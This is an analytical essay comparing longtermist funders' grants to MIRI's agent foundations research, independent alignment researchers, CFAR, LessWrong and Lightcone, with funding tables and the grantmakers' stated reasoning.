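Ben could try to persuade Ana, or he could ask the funder to give her less weight or remove the grant in the final adjustments. In rounds with a veto, he could also deny the lab the publicity and apparent approval of six evaluators, though not necessarily the money. The veto put Ben in an awkward position too, because readers might think he approved of the grant if he didn't use it.

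### Does the method explain the portfolios?

SFF's grant lists from late 2019 to late 2021 do not fit the idea that its unusual grants came from its preference for projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". If they had, those grants should have made up a fairly steady share of each round, with a larger share when there was no veto.

| Round | Veto | All listed grants | Outside the main fields | Share |
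|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Yes | $2.0m | $0.5m | 25% |
| Early 2020 | No | $1.8m | $0.1m | 7% |
| Late 2020 | Yes | $3.6m | $0.2m | 5% |
| Early 2021 | Yes | $9.8m | $0.7–1.0m | 7–10% |
| Late 2021 | No | $9.6m | $0.7m | 7% |

The fourth column counts projects that were clearly outside AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and effective altruism community building. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund round of late 2019, these included longevity research, meditation and charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules. The figure for early 2021 is a range because two little-known grantees are hard to classify.

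The count leaves out rationality groups and two other borderline cases: the Topos Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Adding those two organisations would raise the first round's share to 40 per cent and the later rounds' shares to between 7 and 22 per cent.

SFF kept the same basic method throughout, so the method cannot explain why the share fell after the first round. The veto does not seem to explain the fall either, since it was in force in the round with the highest share. This is weak evidence about the veto, because a vetoed grant would not appear on the list. There were also only five rounds, each with different applicants and partly different recommenders. Habryka was the only named recommender in all five.

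Vetoes also depend on how contentious a project is, and an odd project may not be contentious. The early 2020 list, from a round without a veto, included $80,000 for Leverage Research, a small group that studied psychology and the history of science. Leverage does not appear on the other four lists. A veto might be the reason, but it is also possible that Leverage did not apply again or that no recommender wanted to fund it.

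The growth in SFF's budget probably had more to do with the change. Grants outside the main fields rose from about $0.5 million in late 2019 to $0.7 million in late 2021, while the total grew almost fivefold. The S-Process tends to direct extra money to applicants that can use a lot of it. Suppose two projects have the same first-dollar value, but one can use $100,000 and the other $1 million. With straight-line functions and a budget of $550,000, the smaller project gets $50,000 and the larger gets $500,000, because at those amounts the next dollar is equally valuable at either project.

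SFF's application process also suited organisations better than individuals. Applicants needed a charity to receive the money, and *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) warned that gathering the information might take several sittings. The 17 recipients listed for that round received an average of $565,000, about nine times LTFF's average grant earlier that year. The two funders would therefore have supported different projects even if their evaluators had agreed about everything.

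The donors' own priorities also mattered. In its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that its largest funder had published a statement of the areas he was more interested in funding. Tallinn is the source of all but $750,000 of the $9.6 million in the fund's list for that round, so the statement must have been his. Applicants could shape their proposals to fit it, and recommenders knew whose money they were giving away. Tallinn also had a say in choosing the recommenders, and could favour some of them over others and change the final amounts. In the last round of 2021, the recommender with the largest share of the money directed roughly twice as much as the one with the smallest.

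A donor with unusual tastes could use their control over the process to support unusual projects, so donors did not necessarily make the grants more conventional. In early 2020, Tallinn was the only listed source of the money for Leverage, although McCaleb and SFF's own account used the same recommenders. Some of these splits between funding sources may have been for convenience. McCaleb was also one of the recommenders in that round, so he both gave advice and decided whose advice to follow.

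Habryka, who had helped to build SFF, later became more critical of it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said he was proud of the S-Process but thought SFF had been risk averse and had strong opinions about which grants it would allow. He was referring to the small board that ran SFF, which could restrict grants regardless of the recommenders' scores. His remarks are one insider's opinion from after 2021, so they are limited evidence about the earlier rounds.

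The S-Process can also serve donors with different priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, as sources of money for its 2026 round.

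## Did Open Philanthropy leave agent foundations to the smaller funders?

Open Philanthropy doubted that agent foundations would do much to reduce the risks of AI, and published its doubts at length. It still gave MIRI, the main organisation in the field, about five times as much as the recorded grants from BERI, LTFF and SFF combined. The smaller funders differed more from Open Philanthropy outside MIRI, where LTFF paid individual researchers and SFF paid a few people and groups, though much of that work was only loosely connected to agent foundations.

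### The 2016 assessment

In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, and reviewed its research first. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to find out what an extra researcher would contribute.

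Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The other concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems much like itself. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them studied each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

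MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, known as logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda as a whole.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Open Philanthropy published these conclusions without the detailed reasoning, so outsiders could not check it.

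The reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Overall, the advisers compared the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no better way to answer the question. It also noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the problem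 better.

Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000. It thought any annual figure between nothing and $1.5 million was defensible. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. It thought that few people were qualified to judge the work, and that MIRI was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources if Open Philanthropy had underrated it. It also wanted to bring more researchers and more varied ideas into a very small field.

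Other reasons had little to do with agent foundations. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing publicly about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others did. MIRI had announced a second research agenda that May, closer to mainstream machine learning, and Open Philanthropy hoped it would produce better results. It also counted the many hours MIRI's staff had spent on the review as a reason for some payment. It weighed these reasons against MIRI's limited contact with academia and its "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication, which Open Philanthropy believed had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

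### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the annual sum it had turned down.

Much of the change came from one very positive review of logical induction, written by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it would not normally give a laboratory so much based on one such opinion, but the review added to the earlier case for MIRI.

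On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now had a more robust case for a narrower claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how much it differed from other work on AI safety. Such a long shot suited Open Philanthropy's hits-based approach. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had made several other AI safety grants. It now aimed to fund about half of MIRI's budget.

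The next grant, in February 2019, was the first to MIRI whose size the committee set by averaging its members' proposals. According to MIRI (2019), the grant was initially worth $2,112,500 over two years and overlapped with the last instalment of the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI were therefore due to rise from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy increased the grant to $2,652,500.

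The 2020 grant was almost three times as large, at $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) described it as its largest grant to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Four years earlier, Open Philanthropy had declined to give MIRI about a third of that annual amount.

These four grants for general support total $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 in 2018 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Adding that grant and leaving out the 2016 one, which came before the period compared here, brings the total to just under $14.3 million.

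### Did someone else pay part of the 2020 grant?

In its announcement, MIRI originally credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to fund Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, initially with about $5 million a year. If he had paid, Open Philanthropy's main funders would have given MIRI about $6.24 million that year, and a tenth of the $14.6 million would have come from Delo.

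Delo never paid, and Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged him. According to an update to Karnofsky's (2019) announcement, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Open Philanthropy had already told a few grantees to expect some of his money, but Moskovitz and Tuna covered all of those grants. MIRI added a correction to its own post, saying that other funders had provided the money and that the size of the grant had not changed.

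Because of the cancelled partnership, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still gives the award as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The larger figure is the right one for this comparison because MIRI received that amount, all of it from Open Philanthropy's usual donors.

### What the smaller funders gave MIRI

The table shows recorded grants for MIRI's own work, in thousands of dollars, by year of award. It leaves out money that passed through MIRI to AI Impacts. A dash means no recorded grant.

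| Year | Open Philanthropy | BERI | LTFF | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,750 | 200 | – | – |
| 2018 | 150 | – | 529 | – |
| 2019 | 2,653 | 600 | 50 | – |
| 2020 | 7,704 | 300 | 100 | 883 |
| Total | 14,256 | 1,100 | 679 | 883 |

The smaller funders' grants come to $2.66 million, so Open Philanthropy gave 5.4 times as much. BERI's figure is probably too low. Timelines Wiki lists $100,000 from BERI in September 2017 and another $100,000 that December, during MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser. But when MIRI announced BERI's $600,000 in April 2019, it described BERI as already one of its largest funders of the past few years. Two grants of $100,000 would hardly fit that description, so BERI may well have given more in 2018. Another $1 million from BERI would reduce the ratio to about four to one.

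BERI gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half of the $600,000 MIRI had expected when it estimated its reserves. SFF's funders then gave MIRI $340,000 in the first half of the year and $543,000 in the second. Tallinn provided $823,000 of that. SFF lists no grant for MIRI's own work in 2021, when its rounds were much larger. MIRI may not have needed the money or may not have applied, and a veto could also have kept a grant off the list in the first of that year's rounds.

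LTFF's largest grant to MIRI, $488,994 in July 2018, hardly reflected an independent judgement about agent foundations. Nick Beckstead, who had been the main investigator of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, made the decision. In EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinions of the organisations. He was paying out all the money in the two EA Funds he managed, and divided it roughly in proportion to each recipient's staff size. MIRI got somewhat more because donors had shown greater interest in LTFF than in the other fund.

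Beckstead suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving staff time, for instance by paying for childcare or better electronics, because lack of funding was holding them back much less than it once had. The grant is therefore poor evidence that LTFF was rescuing research Open Philanthropy had neglected.

The new LTFF team that took over later in 2018 gave MIRI much less. That November it granted $40,000 towards research directions MIRI had recently described, which EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) called "one promising approach to AI alignment research". In April 2019 it gave $50,000. Oliver Habryka considered MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future, but he explained that the grant was small because he thought MIRI's finances were solid enough that another dollar would do more elsewhere.

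Habryka was not sure this was right. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, he pointed out that a few projects probably account for much of the good a field does. The qualities that make a project exceptional, such as its staff and choice of problem, also tend to last as it grows. A funder that has found such a project should perhaps keep giving to it after its most urgent needs are met. But he doubted that he could identify the best projects reliably, and he worried that too much money could lead an organisation to hire too fast. He wrote that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give each year.

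The small grants therefore do not show that LTFF's managers thought less of MIRI than Open Philanthropy did. Habryka seems to have thought more of it, and he gave little partly because MIRI already had enough money, much of it from Open Philanthropy.

Helen Toner, who recommended LTFF's $100,000 grant to MIRI in April 2020, found MIRI hard to evaluate, as Open Philanthropy had. Its public work did not fit neatly into an existing discipline, and the case for it depended on guesses about how AI would develop. But she saw enough evidence of good work in the team's record and some recent hires (EA Funds, *April 2020*, 2020). She also counted it in MIRI's favor that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted one of its papers on decision theory. This was evidence of quality from reviewers outside the field, which Open Philanthropy had found hard to obtain in 2016.

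The smaller funders may have given MIRI a larger share of their money than Open Philanthropy did. In 2019 BERI gave it $600,000 and LTFF gave it $50,000, together about 12 per cent of the smaller funders' recorded grants that year. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI was about 3 per cent of its longtermist giving in 2019, or 8 per cent without its unusually large award to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One year is a small sample, and any unrecorded BERI grants to other organisations would lower the 12 per cent.

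Through BERI and SFF, Tallinn probably supplied about 70 per cent of the smaller funders' money for MIRI. Beckstead's grant made up another 18 per cent. The new LTFF team's three grants totalled $190,000, just over 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave.

### How much of MIRI's money went to agent foundations?

Almost all the grants in the table were for general support, so they don't show how much MIRI spent on agent foundations. MIRI had two research agendas from 2016, and Open Philanthropy had reviewed only one of them in any depth. Open Philanthropy expected its 2017 grant to pay mostly for salaries, including those of engineers and support staff. It listed internships, a summer fellowship and workshops for computer scientists among the activities for the 2019 grant.

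MIRI also kept much of its research private. In EA Funds' April 2020 report, Toner said that MIRI had done this for strategic reasons and that it made the organisation harder to assess. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of MIRI's spending between 2018 and 2021 went to agent foundations, and counting all of it would overstate the total.

This uncertainty does not much affect the comparison between funders, because all of them mainly gave MIRI general support. If MIRI spent half its money on agent foundations, Open Philanthropy's share would be about $7 million and the smaller funders' about $1.3 million. The uncertainty matters more when comparing MIRI with independent researchers, whose grants usually paid for one person's work on a stated topic.

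### Researchers outside MIRI

LTFF contributed most clearly by funding individuals. Its April 2019 round included $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who wanted to write what he called a "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis. He was interested in corrigibility (designing an AI that lets people correct it) and mild optimisation (designing one that pursues a goal without going to extremes).

Turner had already proposed a way to limit an AI's side effects. A machine told to make paperclips, for example, should make a few thousand and stop, without taking over the world's factories to make more. His method, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Seizing a factory would greatly increase the machine's ability to achieve many other goals, so the penalty would be large.

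The work was close to agent foundations, because Turner was looking for a precise account of what it means for an agent to affect its environment. It also drew on MIRI's second, more practical agenda. Habryka doubted this line of research, and he stressed in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he was endorsing how Turner worked, not his research direction. Without the good opinions of researchers he trusted, he would have worried that the grant might draw attention away from better ideas.

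Alex Zhu's three grants of $30,000 in the same round all went to what the Long-Term Future Fund called "deconfusion research", which tries to make vague basic concepts clear enough to work with. The researchers' subjects differed a good deal:

- David Girardo wanted to find the basic elements from which a mind could build layered abstractions. He drew on several branches of mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI, had also recommended him.
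- Anand Srinivasan was looking for ways to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot think about. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can represent patterns of stones and future moves but nothing resembling a plan to seize power. Srinivasan hoped to replace that intuition with a proof.
- Nikhil Kunapuli studied how organisms and ecosystems survive mutations that one might expect to destroy them, hoping to learn how an AI could explore safely or cope with unfamiliar conditions. His work was the furthest from agent foundations, though he was also trying to clarify basic concepts.

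In August 2019 LTFF also paid Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to study self-reference, a subject close to that of the paper on self-reasoning systems that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read. In April 2020 it gave $10,000 to Vincent Luczkow, a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for a project on limiting an AI's impact. Adam Gleave, who recommended the grant, gave mostly practical reasons in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020): Mila's stipends seemed low, and the money would free Luczkow from having to teach for extra income.

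The grants to Turner, Girardo, Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Luczkow add up to $130,000, less than 1 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. Gietelink Oldenziel's grant would bring the total to about $160,000 if it was near the average for its round. But $30,000 could pay for a recipient to do several months of research without having to satisfy an employer or supervisor.

LTFF was paying people outside MIRI, but in the case of Zhu's three grants it still relied on MIRI's researchers to judge the work.

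SFF's grants were much larger and are harder to classify. The closest to agent foundations was $898,000 from Tallinn for Andrew Critch at CHAI in the first half of 2021, slightly more than SFF's funders had given MIRI in all of 2020. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI. SFF lists among his current interests logical uncertainty and open-source game theory (the study of how programs behave when they can read each other's code), both of which belong to agent foundations.

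But Critch is also interested in how to prevent arms races between countries and AI companies, and his current list of interests may not reflect what he worked on in 2021. The grant was for general support of his work, so agent foundations may have received only part of it. Critch had also set up SFF and advised Tallinn on his giving. His grant is therefore weak evidence of how a less well-connected researcher in the same field would have fared.

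The Topos Institute received $895,000 in total: $150,000 in late 2019, $295,000 in late 2020 and $450,000 in late 2021. Its mathematicians work mainly on category theory, a general theory of how structures relate and combine. Some researchers use category theory to think about agents, as Girardo did, but it has many other uses. The Topos grants are best seen as support for mathematics that might help agent foundations. Median Group, a small research nonprofit, received at least $148,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's funders in 2019 and 2020. The fund lists the purpose only as general support, which isn't enough information to count the money as agent foundations funding.

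Even if all these grants counted in full, the smaller funders would have given the field about $4.7 million, including about $2.1 million outside MIRI. That total is a third of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI alone. A stricter count would leave out Topos and Median Group, and probably part of Critch's grant.

### Belief in the research, or deference to a committee?

Open Philanthropy was clearly the largest funder of agent foundations, but it is less clear why. It gave the most money after it had stopped publishing new assessments of the research. For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the amount came from the "aggregated judgments" of its committee. Its staff may have remained as sceptical as in 2016 and deferred to people who liked MIRI more.

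The 2017 grant counts against this reading. Open Philanthropy made it before the committee existed, mainly because an expert thought well of MIRI's technical work. Staff had already decided that the research was a long shot worth funding at $1.25 million a year.

The committee also included Open Philanthropy's own staff, and one enthusiast could hardly have raised the average to $7.7 million. If four members of a five-person committee had proposed nothing, the fifth would have had to propose $38.5 million. Several members must have wanted to give MIRI a lot of money. Open Philanthropy reported only the final figure, so we can't tell whether its staff or the outside advisers wanted to give more.

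MIRI's growth explains much of the increase. Its budget had risen from about $2 million in 2016 to a predicted $7.3 million a year for 2020 and 2021, if the 2020 support of $4.38 million a year was 60 per cent of it. Had Open Philanthropy kept to its 2017 aim of covering about half, it would have paid around $3.7 million a year. On these figures, about $0.7 million a year of the 2020 support reflects a decision to cover a larger share. Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund a larger budget may also have contributed to MIRI's growth.

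The sceptical assessment also involved deference, since in 2016 staff had relied heavily on technical advisers who were reading individual papers. The later committee chose its members for their knowledge of the organisations. Someone who found the papers unimpressive could still think that MIRI had unusually thoughtful people and a record of noticing important problems early. Open Philanthropy had said something close to this in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 while remaining unconvinced of the research.

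This kind of support was hard to get outside MIRI. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's long history, its influence on other researchers and its difference from the rest of the field, which could outweigh doubts about MIRI's papers. A doctoral student working on similar problems had no such history. Open Philanthropy may have supported some researchers outside MIRI through pooled grants or other programmes that its database does not show clearly, but LTFF was the funder that invited them to apply directly.

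## Who paid for the rationality community's organisations?

Between 2017 and 2021, the smaller funders gave CFAR about twice as much for its own work as Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy seems to have given LessWrong nothing until 2022. But it gave MIRI about five times as much as the other three funders together.

Open Philanthropy valued CFAR mainly for bringing talented people into effective altruism, while the LTFF manager who wrote about CFAR cared more about how well people in the community reasoned.

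The table shows recorded grants in thousands of dollars, by year of award. It leaves out summer programmes for school students, which Open Philanthropy funded separately through CFAR.

| Year | CFAR, from Open Philanthropy | CFAR, from the smaller funders | LessWrong and Lightcone, from the smaller funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | 100 | – |
| 2018 | 1,000 | 974 | 100 |
| 2019 | – | 410 | 260 |
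| 2020 | 375 | 254 | 430 |
| 2021 | – | 1,207 | 1,935 |
| Total | 1,375 | 2,945 | 2,725 |

The SFF figures come from its homepage, which omits Tallinn's own grants in the late 2019 round, so the last two columns may be slightly too low. The comparison also depends on its start date. Counting the summer programmes and all grants since 2016, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $3.6 million, more than the smaller funders' $2.9 million.

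### What Open Philanthropy wanted from CFAR

Open Philanthropy made its first grant through CFAR in May 2016, giving $304,000 for SPARC, a two-week summer programme for students with exceptional mathematical ability. According to its *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016), Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because it thought highly of several instructors and of the programme as a whole. The people running SPARC included Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's research that year.

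Open Philanthropy wanted SPARC to hire a logistics manager so that Christiano and Steinhardt, who were unpaid, could spend more time on other work. The grant provided $137,000 for the first year, compared with SPARC's entire budget of about $90,000 the year before. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the manager would report to CFAR, because it had doubts about how CFAR was run.

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years despite doubts about how CFAR was run. Its *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes CFAR's management and operations as "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". Open Philanthropy also judged that CFAR had made only limited improvements in the previous two years. But CFAR was short of money, partly because its 2015 winter fundraiser had gone poorly, and believed that more funding would help it fix these problems.

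Most of the grant was for improving how CFAR operated, with $720,000 planned for higher salaries, an executive assistant, an operations employee, outside accountants and other improvements. Only $100,000 was for scholarships to its workshops. Another $120,000 paid for EuroSPARC, a pilot version of SPARC in Europe.

Open Philanthropy said its main interest in the workshops was that they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It especially hoped that more of them would go on to work on the risks of AI. It gave three examples of CFAR's influence:

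- CFAR's workshops seemed to have played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute.
- A summer programme that CFAR ran in 2015 had recruited researchers for MIRI.
- The founder of Wave, a company that made it cheaper to send money abroad, credited CFAR with influencing its success.

Within months, Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations also lowered the value it placed on the second example, one of CFAR's clearest successes. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished its review of MIRI, and its estimate was substantially lower.

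Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without a background in machine learning, when the field needed more people with one. Before renewing the grant, it wanted CFAR to publish figures on how many participants had changed their career plans. It also asked for better accounts, regular reports and more effective fundraising.

CFAR largely met its targets for organisational improvement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018). In January 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million over two years. From then on, Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether CFAR could show that its programmes led people into more useful careers. This is hard to show, because someone who leaves a software job for AI safety after a workshop may already have been planning to leave.

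Open Philanthropy made its next and last general support grant to CFAR in 2020. It gave $375,000 as an "exit grant" to provide about a year of operating support. Its account of why it valued CFAR had barely changed since 2018, and it did not explain why it was leaving. The obvious guess is that CFAR's evidence about careers fell short, since Open Philanthropy had made such evidence the main test. It may also have had other reasons, such as doubts about CFAR's plans or better uses for the money.

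Open Philanthropy continued to fund the summer programmes. It lists grants of $340,000 for the European Summer Program on Rationality, probably awarded in 2017, and $560,000 for SPARC in January 2018. Including the first SPARC grant and the EuroSPARC pilot, these programmes received $1.3 million before 2022, more than a third of everything Open Philanthropy had given through CFAR. It gave SPARC another $700,000 in 2022, two years after the exit grant.

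### What the smaller funders paid CFAR for

BERI gave CFAR $100,000 in December 2017 and $800,000 in January 2018, which made it CFAR's largest funder among the three by then. Open Philanthropy also renewed its support for CFAR that January and made a grant for SPARC, CFAR's summer programme, bringing the two funders' awards for the month to $2.36 million. Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and BERI's most likely came from Tallinn. Critch, who guided BERI's grants, had co-founded CFAR.

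LTFF's first grant to CFAR, $174,021 in the summer of 2018, closely followed Open Philanthropy's judgement. It came from the same EA Funds payout in which Nick Beckstead made LTFF's largest grant to MIRI. Beckstead had also investigated Open Philanthropy's general support for CFAR in 2016 and 2018.

The new team's grant of $150,000 to CFAR in April 2019 is more informative, because Oliver Habryka explained it at length. It was the largest grant of the round and three times what LTFF gave MIRI. Habryka had fewer doubts about MIRI, but CFAR needed the money more. In the autumn of 2018, CFAR had decided not to hold a fundraiser. It believed it had made serious mistakes over a decision by a community dispute panel it had set up, and thought it would be in poor taste to ask for donations before investigating and explaining those mistakes.

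In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Habryka wrote that without a grant CFAR might have to lay off a significant part of its staff or take some other irreversible step. Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest regular funder, was supporting it with a two-year grant of $500,000 a year that still had several months to run, but this was evidently not enough to keep CFAR secure.

Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done good in three ways. They trained people, some of whom became much more effective in their work. They brought people on the edge of the community into closer contact with those working on existential risk. They also spread standards for good discussion and reasoning, which was the benefit he cared about most.

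His main example was Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Suppose one person thinks an AI laboratory should publish its research and another disagrees. They might find that both would switch sides if they changed their view of how soon competitors would reach the same results. They can then investigate that question instead of repeating their conclusions.

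Habryka believed such habits might account for most of the value of the rationality and effective altruism communities. He argued that the early case for worrying about AI could not be tested by experiment. It depended on philosophical reasoning and models of technological progress, and many intelligent people distrust arguments of that kind. The case could gain support only among people who could assess it carefully without experimental evidence.

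This also explains his doubts about CFAR. He wrote that all its founding staff and many other early employees had left, including Critch and Julia Galef, though he was unsure how far the executive director, Anna Salamon, had stepped back. He had the impression that the remaining staff were not excited by the introductory workshops and cared more about personal productivity than about finding out what was true. If so, CFAR might keep helping its participants but lose the benefit he most wanted to pay for. He recommended enough money to prevent drastic cuts before the next round, when he hoped to understand CFAR's prospects better.

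### Recruiting people or improving their reasoning?

Open Philanthropy and Habryka would have judged some workshops quite differently. If 20 people who already work on existential risk learned to disagree more productively at a workshop, but none of them changed jobs, Habryka would count it as a success. Open Philanthropy would see very little benefit under its test of better careers. If a gifted mathematics student decided at a workshop to work on AI safety without learning to reason any better, Open Philanthropy would probably count that as a success, and Habryka would be less impressed.

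LTFF's and Open Philanthropy's aims overlapped. Habryka listed recruitment among CFAR's benefits, and by 2018 Open Philanthropy was describing its interest as connecting people with effective altruism's "way of thinking" as well as with the community. They differed in which benefit they put first. But Habryka was one manager, and his opinions may not have been typical of LTFF. They also don't show why SFF's funders supported CFAR, since SFF lists the purpose only as general support.

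LTFF's managers recommended another $150,000 for CFAR in August 2019 but did not pay it. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) listed CFAR among the applicants that had found other funding or chosen a different project. SFF may have been the other source, although LTFF did not identify the funder. SFF gave CFAR $110,000 in its first round that year and $150,000 in its second.

SFF then gave CFAR $254,000 in late 2020 and $1,207,000 in early 2021. The second was the largest grant listed in its round and came entirely from Tallinn. Of the $1,721,000 that SFF gave CFAR between 2019 and 2021, $1,226,000 was listed as coming from Tallinn, $23,000 from McCaleb and the rest from SFF's own account. Including BERI's two grants, Tallinn probably supplied at least 70 per cent of what the smaller funders gave CFAR.

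### LessWrong and Lightcone

SFF lists CFAR as the receiving charity for $4.3 million in 2019–2021, but about 60 per cent of that was for LessWrong and its successor organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure.

BERI gave LessWrong $100,000 in early 2018. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then gave it $260,000 in 2019, $430,000 in 2020 and $1,055,000 in the first half of 2021. In the second half of 2021, SFF gave another $880,000, listed under the name Lightcone Infrastructure. SFF's grants to LessWrong and Lightcone totalled $2,365,000 over 2020 and 2021. In 2021, they received considerably more from SFF than CFAR did.

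This money depended a little less on Tallinn. The Casey and Family Foundation, an early donor to BERI, contributed $500,000 of Lightcone's grant in late 2021. McCaleb had given LessWrong $30,000 the year before. Almost everything else came from Tallinn, BERI's grants programme or SFF's account. Habryka ran LessWrong and was a recommender in SFF's rounds from late 2019 on, so one of the people judging these applications had his own project among them.

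SFF did not publish its reasons for supporting LessWrong either. In his write-up of a different LTFF grant, to the forecasting developer Ozzie Gooen, Habryka explained why he had chosen to work on LessWrong himself. He argued that people trying to improve the long-run future were still confused about which problems they needed to solve, and that to make progress, many of them had to be able to work on the same questions and record what they learned. He thought better websites could help with this and that they could still be improved easily.

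Open Philanthropy probably did not fund LessWrong before September 2022. Any earlier grant would most likely have gone through CFAR, and none of the grants Open Philanthropy lists for CFAR names LessWrong. Open Philanthropy also usually mentions its previous support when it renews a grant, but its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, which describes the 2022 award, mentions none. A little of its money may still have reached LessWrong indirectly, because in 2019 CFAR was giving LessWrong operational support and Open Philanthropy was helping to pay CFAR's running costs.

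Open Philanthropy's 2022 award was two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years. That was more than the smaller funders had given LessWrong and Lightcone in the previous four years combined, though at $2.25 million a year it was close to what SFF had provided in 2021. In a brief explanation, Open Philanthropy described Lightcone's work as improving human rationality and the long-run future, for instance by running LessWrong and an office space, and said the grants fitted its aim of enlarging the community concerned with catastrophic risks. It did not say whether it had changed its mind about LessWrong or was mainly interested in the offices.

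Open Philanthropy's next grant suggests that it valued LessWrong for longer than some of Lightcone's other work. It gave Lightcone another $2.96 million over two years, which Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) dates to October 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploring new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work.

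Good Ventures withdrew from this kind of work in 2024, but Moskovitz later resumed funding Lightcone, which ran LessWrong. SFF's list for 2026 includes $3,011,000 from him for Lightcone and $178,000 from Tallinn, plus another $493,000 from Tallinn if Lightcone raised money elsewhere. In the same round, CFAR received only $5,000, all from Tallinn.

### Smaller grants to the community

LTFF could also pay for community work that was too small or informal to have an organisation behind it. In April 2019 it gave Eli Tyre $30,000 for a variety of projects. He had organised workshops on Double Crux, advised newcomers and helped to run a three-day conversation between two AI researchers, Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant. Many of these projects had no budget to pay him. The grant let him hire contractors and pay other community members for their help, so LTFF was in effect trusting him to make small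 spending decisions.

The same round included $20,000 for Connor Flexman to work with John Salvatier, who was trying to find ways for experts in one field to pass their skills to experts in another. Habryka was more hesitant about this grant. He had seen little outside evidence of Flexman's judgement, and they lived in the same house. He relied partly on a strong recommendation from Salvatier.

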